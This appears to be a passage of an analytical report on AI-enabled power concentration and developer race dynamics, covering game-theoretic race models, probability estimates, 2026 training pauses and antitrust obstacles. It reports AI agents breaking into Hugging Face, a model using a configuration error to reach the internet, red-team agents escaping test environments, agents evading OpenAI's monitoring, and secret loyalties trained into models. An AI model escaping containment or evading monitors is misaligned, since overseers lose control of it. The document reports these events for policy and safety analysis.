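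The comparison with nuclear weapons is seriously flawed because a nuclear state can retaliate after an attack, while a state that relies on sabotage has to act before its rival succeeds. It must therefore judge from outside how close the rival is. Nobody can reliably do that now, since developers keep their newest models to themselves and use the same data centres for chatbots and research. A government that misjudges could act too late to stop its rival, or so early that it starts a war over an ordinary training run. The paper recommends more transparency about data centres and clear warnings about what would lead to escalation, which would help if rivals trusted the information.

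Sabotage also only delays the leader, because a developer can keep copies of its models and code in several places and move its work to other computers. If each successful attack delays the leader by three months and the follower is six months behind, the follower needs two successes to catch up, and the leader will be better prepared for the second. An attack that destroyed most of the leader's chips would cause a much longer delay, but it would be much harder to distinguish from an act of war.

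The paper's historical examples give little support to the idea that states carry out such threats against strong opponents. Nobody acted on Russell's proposal. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did nothing, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons. A covert cyberattack on a data centre is easier to deny than an air raid, so governments may be more willing to try it.

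Under MAIM, the possibility of sabotage makes a quick, uncontested victory over other great powers less likely, though it adds to the risk of war. It does much less to protect the leading country's citizens from a takeover by someone within that country. China might sabotage an American project that threatened China, but it couldn't easily tell that an American executive had built a secret loyalty into the Pentagon's software.

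### Where a figure of 23% comes from

nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, tries to put probabilities on these routes. The essay appeared in Forethought's newsletter in November, and the figures are one author's own. They put the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. This assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend.

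Presidents, prime ministers or other national leaders take part in over half of these takeovers. Of all the routes, nonplus gives the highest probabilities to two. In one, an autocracy pulls ahead of democratic countries in AI, and in the other, the leader of a democracy joins forces with a top AI company. Routes led by the head of an AI company add up to only about 8%. The main reason given is that a company would also have to overcome its own government, which could notice the growing threat and step in.

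The estimates are lower once both assumptions are treated as uncertain. Someone who gives superintelligence a 70% chance of arriving this century, and alignment a 50% chance of being solved if it does, would put the probability of this kind of takeover at 23% × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 8%. The company routes would fall to about 3%. These figures exclude every future in which people fail to control their AI, including those in which a small group seizes power first and then loses it to its own systems.

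The author arrived at the estimates by combining gut feelings with a simple model, whose inputs are themselves more detailed gut feelings. Such a model can help keep someone's opinions consistent, but it adds no evidence for them. Small changes in the inputs can also change the result a lot. In an invented example, if a company has a 50% chance of getting far enough ahead, its head then has a 40% chance of trying to seize power, and the attempt has a 40% chance of succeeding, the overall probability is 8%. Raising each input by ten percentage points gives 15%, and lowering each by ten gives less than 4%. Nobody has the data to say which inputs are right, and nonplus says that the ranges are wide.

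The definition affects the answer too. The Chinese Communist Party chose a Politburo of 24 members in 2022, which is just small enough to meet the definition. A future leadership of 30 that ran the world would not count toward the 23%, although most people would hardly notice the difference.

Other estimates don't narrow the range. *concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* estimates a probability of more than 50% that the world is heading for a stable autocracy by default. That is a different outcome, since an autocracy could rule one country or have thousands of people near the top. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* criticizes seemingly precise claims about catastrophic risk in general, and calls for examining the pathways to disaster and the assumptions behind the mathematics. The Forethought essay at least sets out its pathways, so readers can change the numbers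 they disagree with.

Its ranking of the routes is more convincing than its percentages, because a company head has to defeat or deceive the government, while a head of government already runs it. However, the 8% depends on the government paying attention to the company, so it is too low if the September accord shows that the government isn't.

### Tests that governments could run

Governments could check some of the steps before a superintelligence exists. A defence ministry could measure its dependence on its main AI supplier by not using it for a month and seeing what stopped working. If a second supplier could take over within days, the leading developer would have little hold over the ministry.

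Secret loyalties would be almost as easy to study. One team could train a hidden loyalty into some models but not others, and independent auditors could then try to tell them apart. A detection rate near 100% would suggest that this route to control is very difficult. If the auditors did no better than chance, a government would have good reason not to give any single developer's AI access to its weapons.

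For the routes that need machines, the best early sign would be how quickly robot production doubles once AI designs both the robots and the factories. Rivals and governments would have plenty of time to respond to a lead of a few months if production doubled every year, but not if it doubled every month. The time from a finished weapon design to the first thousand working copies would be just as informative.

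The most direct test would be a government's first order to a leading developer to stop using an internal model. If the company complied within days and inspectors could confirm it, the 8% estimate for the company routes would look too high. If the company's lawyers delayed the order in court for longer than the company's lead over the next developer, the government's legal powers would be a much weaker safeguard than they appear.

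## Does a race among a few rivals weaken safety?

Nearly every route to control depends on the leader's AI doing what the leader wants. A developer can make this more likely by testing its models for longer and fixing the problems it finds, but the delay shrinks its lead. Rivals may therefore push each other into taking too little care. Researchers have built two simple mathematical models of this problem, and developers' actions in 2026 offer a first chance to compare the theory with practice.

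### How much safety a racing team gives up

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, with every value between 0 and µ equally likely, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works safely with probability s, whatever precautions the losers took, and otherwise causes a disaster.

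The number µ sets how much skill matters compared with taking risks. If µ is 0.1, a team with no precautions always beats a completely safe one. If µ is 10, dropping every precaution gains a team only one point, while teams' capabilities range over ten points.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between teams. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

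Take two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1, where neither knows its own capability or the other's. Both start with a safety level of 0.8. If one team cuts its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 51%. Winning is worth 0.8 to it on average and losing is worth nothing, so it gains 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008. The cut also makes its AI slightly more dangerous if it wins, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. Each team therefore has a reason to cut, and both continue until the gain equals the loss, at s = 0.5, where the chance of disaster is 50%. In general, teams that don't know anyone's capability stop at s = µ/(en), or at complete safety if that is more than 1.

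If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. Suppose the leader's capability is 0.9 and the follower's is 0.6, with e = 1. The leader lowers its safety to 0.3, which gives it a score of 0.6, just enough to hold off a follower that takes no precautions. Its safety level is always its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. The leader therefore takes every precaution if it is far enough ahead and none if it is level with its rival.

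The table applies the formulas to five cases and gives the chance of disaster in percent.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | µ | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50 | 67 | 67 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 67 | 75 | 75 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 90 | 91 | 91 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 56 | 42 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 33 | 42 |

More teams usually mean more danger. In a crowded race, each team is less likely to win, so it loses less by making its own AI dangerous, while cutting safety improves its chances as much as before. But more teams can reduce the danger when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five.

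In Armstrong and colleagues' model, less enmity between teams always makes the race safer. They were surprised to find that the race is more dangerous when teams know their own and each other's capabilities, because a team takes more risks if it knows that it is weak or that a rival is close behind. This is a reason not to tell developers exactly how close they are to each other, although secrecy can also undermine the trust they would need for an agreement.

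Nobody has measured µ or e for AI, so none of these percentages is a forecast. The 50% figure comes from setting both to 1.

### When two governments would rather stop

In that model, a disaster is never worse for a team than losing to its bitterest enemy. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) remove this limit in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* and ask when two self-interested states would accept a moratorium on superintelligence. Each state can pause, which is completely safe, or race, which improves its chance of winning but brings a 15% risk of disaster if it wins. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W, and a disaster −C.

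W is the winner's advantage. At W = 0 losing is as good as winning, and at W = 1 the loser gets nothing. C, the harm from losing control of a superintelligence, has no upper limit. σ is uncertainty, and the larger it is, the less a lead in capability helps to predict the winner.

Let p be a state's chance of winning if both states make the same choice. It will pause alongside a rival that pauses if

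C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15/σ)) × (1 − p) − 1

and it will pause even though its rival is racing if

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15) × (exp(0.15/σ) − 1) × (1 − p) − 1

where exp is the exponential function. For two evenly matched states, p is 0.5, and C has to be at least this large:

| W | σ | To pause if the rival pauses | To pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
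| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the top row, both states race if they think a disaster would be less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does. Between those thresholds, each will pause if it trusts the other to pause, which is the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman described. Cutting the winner's advantage to 0.7 or doubling the uncertainty roughly halves the first threshold. More uncertainty has a much larger effect on the second, because a state that pauses alone is then less certain to lose.

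When the states are unequal, the danger comes from the follower racing. Suppose W = 1, σ = 0.1 and C = 2, and the leader would win 88% of the time if both raced or both paused. The leader then pauses even if the follower races, because it has more to fear from a disaster than from losing. The follower races because this is its only good chance of winning, which lowers the leader's chance to 62%. This is a problem for plans to give one careful developer a long lead and rely on it to slow down.

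Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether anyone can build a superintelligence. But in their formulas one of the two states always builds it, and σ affects only which one. They show that an unpredictable race favours a pause, but not what the two states would do if they thought a superintelligence might be impossible to build.

The paper concedes that the conditions for a moratorium currently look limited, but argues that governments and the public increasingly fear losing control of AI. It cites open letters, polls, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the new government safety institutes. This is weak evidence of what governments will accept now, since Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The paper is also a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published a statement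 calling for such a ban.

### What both models leave out

Each contestant in these models makes one decision, and the race ends when somebody wins. Real developers release a new AI system every few months, see what the others do and change their plans. A developer that loses one round can still build a dangerous system in the next. Neither model includes inspectors, or the domestic politics that make a government care more about the next election than the long run.

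Both also assume that safety always slows development, and at a fixed rate. In the moratorium model, the same 15% is both the danger of racing and the size of the head start it gives. In reality, a precaution might take very little time and prevent a lot of harm, or the reverse. Roussel and colleagues say that a more realistic model would let a state continue developing AI while putting more effort into safety. That is much closer to what AI companies have done than either a full race or a full stop.

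Competition might even improve safety. Amodei says that when people join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies often become more interested in the practice. He calls this a race to the top. Thezvi thinks the effect is real, but objects that Anthropic also encourages others to race by racing to superintelligence itself. A company in second place could set the same good example.

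### A promise that depends on the lead

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous models, Anthropic used to promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped this promise from the version that took effect in February 2026. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

This resembles how the leader behaves in *Racing to the Precipice* when everyone knows who is ahead, where the leader has room for precautions only if its lead is wide. Kaplan's explanation, that stopping alone would not help anyone, describes the same incentive. The change is the clearest single piece of evidence that competition weakens safety commitments, because the company itself gave competition as the reason. But this evidence concerns what Anthropic promised rather than what it did, and a few months later it delayed its own training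 even though it had no obvious lead.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused

The table lists the main cases. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model earns higher scores for better results.

| Developer | What it held back | When | Early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Release of Mythos | February to June | Ended |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models it meant to release | Two weeks, announced 18 August | Resumed |
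| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August | Resumed |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Resumed |
| Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | November to January at the earliest | Still on hold |

OpenAI's August pause came after its agents broke into Hugging Face and the company found that Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) reports that Altman expected the pause to affect later releases but not the next one. OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. The company also introduced monitoring meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes about 20% as much compute as the work it monitors. Such estimates are rarely published for safety measures.

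In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its test environments. They found unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training after 11 days. Even a short pause can therefore make a company's systems more secure, though fixing such flaws is much easier than making an AI that doesn't try to escape. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had separately found ways for agents to avoid OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired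 those affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not checked the repairs.

OpenAI also delayed releasing GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its own safety criteria. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). People at both companies have discussed keeping future models internal or stopping the training of more advanced ones, but neither company has announced a general halt.

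Anthropic wrote at the end of August that it had paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. It is also delaying the pre-training of its next model for longer, although no incident preceded this delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company first wanted better security for its model weights and better alignment. Smaller research projects continue. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models to safety and security work, with more than 100 other employees to follow. Anthropic says it will extend the pre-training delay if it isn't satisfied by January. It has also suspended the general release of some newer models.

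### Did the rivals gain?

There is little sign that Anthropic gained much from OpenAI's pauses. In the second quarter, before the pauses, Anthropic's revenue was a little over $11.5 billion, about 1.7 times OpenAI's $6.7 billion. The ratio was the same in the third quarter. At the end of November, the two companies' best public models were level on Epoch AI's index.

But OpenAI's two training pauses lasted only 25 days in total, and losing 25 days of training may not affect revenue until much later. Anthropic was also holding back some of its own training for part of that time. Both companies expected to resume within weeks, so their pauses provide little evidence of how a six-month pause would affect a developer.

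A six-week delay is more serious, because it is nearly as long as the typical lead on Epoch AI's index, which lasts seven weeks. It also loses more progress than it once would have. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that METR found in November that AI help makes Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay became news, but Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. Nobody can tell how far the delay has set Anthropic back until the next generation of models comes out.

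Amodei estimated in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back. This is the best available example of a developer sacrificing some of its lead for caution. But the account is the company's own, and a developer can keep using a model for research before releasing it to customers.

Sceptics doubt that all of these pauses were made for safety reasons. 刘 quotes the suspicion that other companies might learn to blame safety when a training run has gone badly. Outsiders would be unable to tell such a pause from one made for safety.

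*Racing to the Precipice* predicts that two developers who know they are exactly level will take no precautions. OpenAI and Anthropic are close to level and still stopped valuable work, so the model exaggerates how far companies will go, at least at today's level of danger. It may still be right that close competition weakens safety. Amodei wants the law to require a wait before a new model helps to build the next one. That wait would be four to six times as long as Anthropic's own 14 days, and UNN attributes the difference to competitive pressure. Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and may lengthen it. Even so, the gap between what a company does alone and what it would like everyone to do is probably the best measure so far of how much the race weakens safety.

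### Three can agree more easily than ten, up to a point

A deal among three developers involves three pairs of rivals who must trust each other, while a deal among ten involves 45. If each developer has a 90% chance of keeping its word, independently of the others, the chance that all of them do is 73% with three developers and 35% with ten. Roussel and colleagues also expect that having more players would make a moratorium harder, though they haven't worked this out.

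The two models also give different results for level rivals. Without an agreement, level rivals are the most dangerous, because either would risk losing the race by slowing down. But level rivals can more easily keep up a mutual pause. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, two equal states will both keep to it once C reaches 1.6. In the example with a leader that would win 88% of the time, the follower won't join until C reaches 3.6, because it has so much to gain from cheating.

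This favours a deal among the leading American companies over one that includes the Chinese developers behind them. A purely American deal would be easier to reach, but it might last only until the Chinese developers caught up. The American companies have made little progress even among themselves, since Anthropic and OpenAI want different kinds of limits.

### What competition law allows

Two or three companies that control a market and agree to slow down look much like a cartel. The Sherman Act, America's main law against cartels, can make it illegal for competitors to agree to produce less. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a joint slowdown could count as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. An existing law that protects joint research covers only part of what the companies would need.

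Six days after Amodei's September essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of other subscribers, according to *Sued for seeking ‘safer AI’* in The Indian Express. They accept that any company may slow down on its own, but allege that these companies agreed to do it together, which could leave customers with fewer improvements for the same price. Executives' public praise for the essay is weak evidence of an agreement, but the case gives the companies' lawyers a good reason to stop them from discussing dates.

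An agreement between rivals may be illegal even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, even though the society argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings. An expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this decision arguably prevents regulators from weighing safety against harm to competition. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. That case differs in an important way, because the carmakers were holding back a technology that would have reduced harm, while AI companies would be holding back one that might cause it.

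AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for an antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Federal Trade Commission head Andrew Ferguson said that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate cooperation on safety and offered to meet any company with a concern.

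Most of the experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce also opposed an exemption, but many wanted clearer guidance. A company can ask the Justice Department for a *business review letter*, in which the department states whether it would challenge a planned agreement. The Chamber is a business lobby and doesn't name the experts, so their answers are only a rough guide to legal opinion.

Competition law is therefore a real obstacle to a private deal on pace, but a much smaller one to other kinds of cooperation. Since 2014, the two American antitrust agencies have said that companies may generally share technical information about cyberattacks. The same would probably apply to sharing a newly found way for AI agents to escape. Mondaq notes that the 2014 statement doesn't settle whether companies can coordinate on capabilities or release dates. If Congress imposed a waiting period on every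 developer, the companies would not need an agreement among themselves. Amodei wants a law for a different reason. He thinks nothing else would make everyone comply.

### Evidence that would settle it

Anthropic's decision in January will be informative if METR's researchers inside the company can say whether the new safety standards have been met. Starting pre-training before meeting them, because OpenAI or Google has just released something better, would be strong evidence that the race weakens safety. If Anthropic instead extends the delay while a rival pulls ahead, the simple models leave out something important about how companies behave.

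Researchers could also test the theory on past releases. If developers disclosed how many days they spent on safety tests before each release and which tests they skipped, anyone could check whether they tested less when a rival was close. A few dozen releases would be enough to show a large effect, but only if developers counted the same things as safety tests.

A business review letter would help show whether the obstacle to an agreement is legal or commercial. Three developers could ask the Justice Department to approve a specific limit, such as a 60-day wait before a new model helps to build the next. If the department refused, competition law would be blocking a deal the companies wanted. If they still didn't sign after it approved the limit, the law would not have been the main obstacle.
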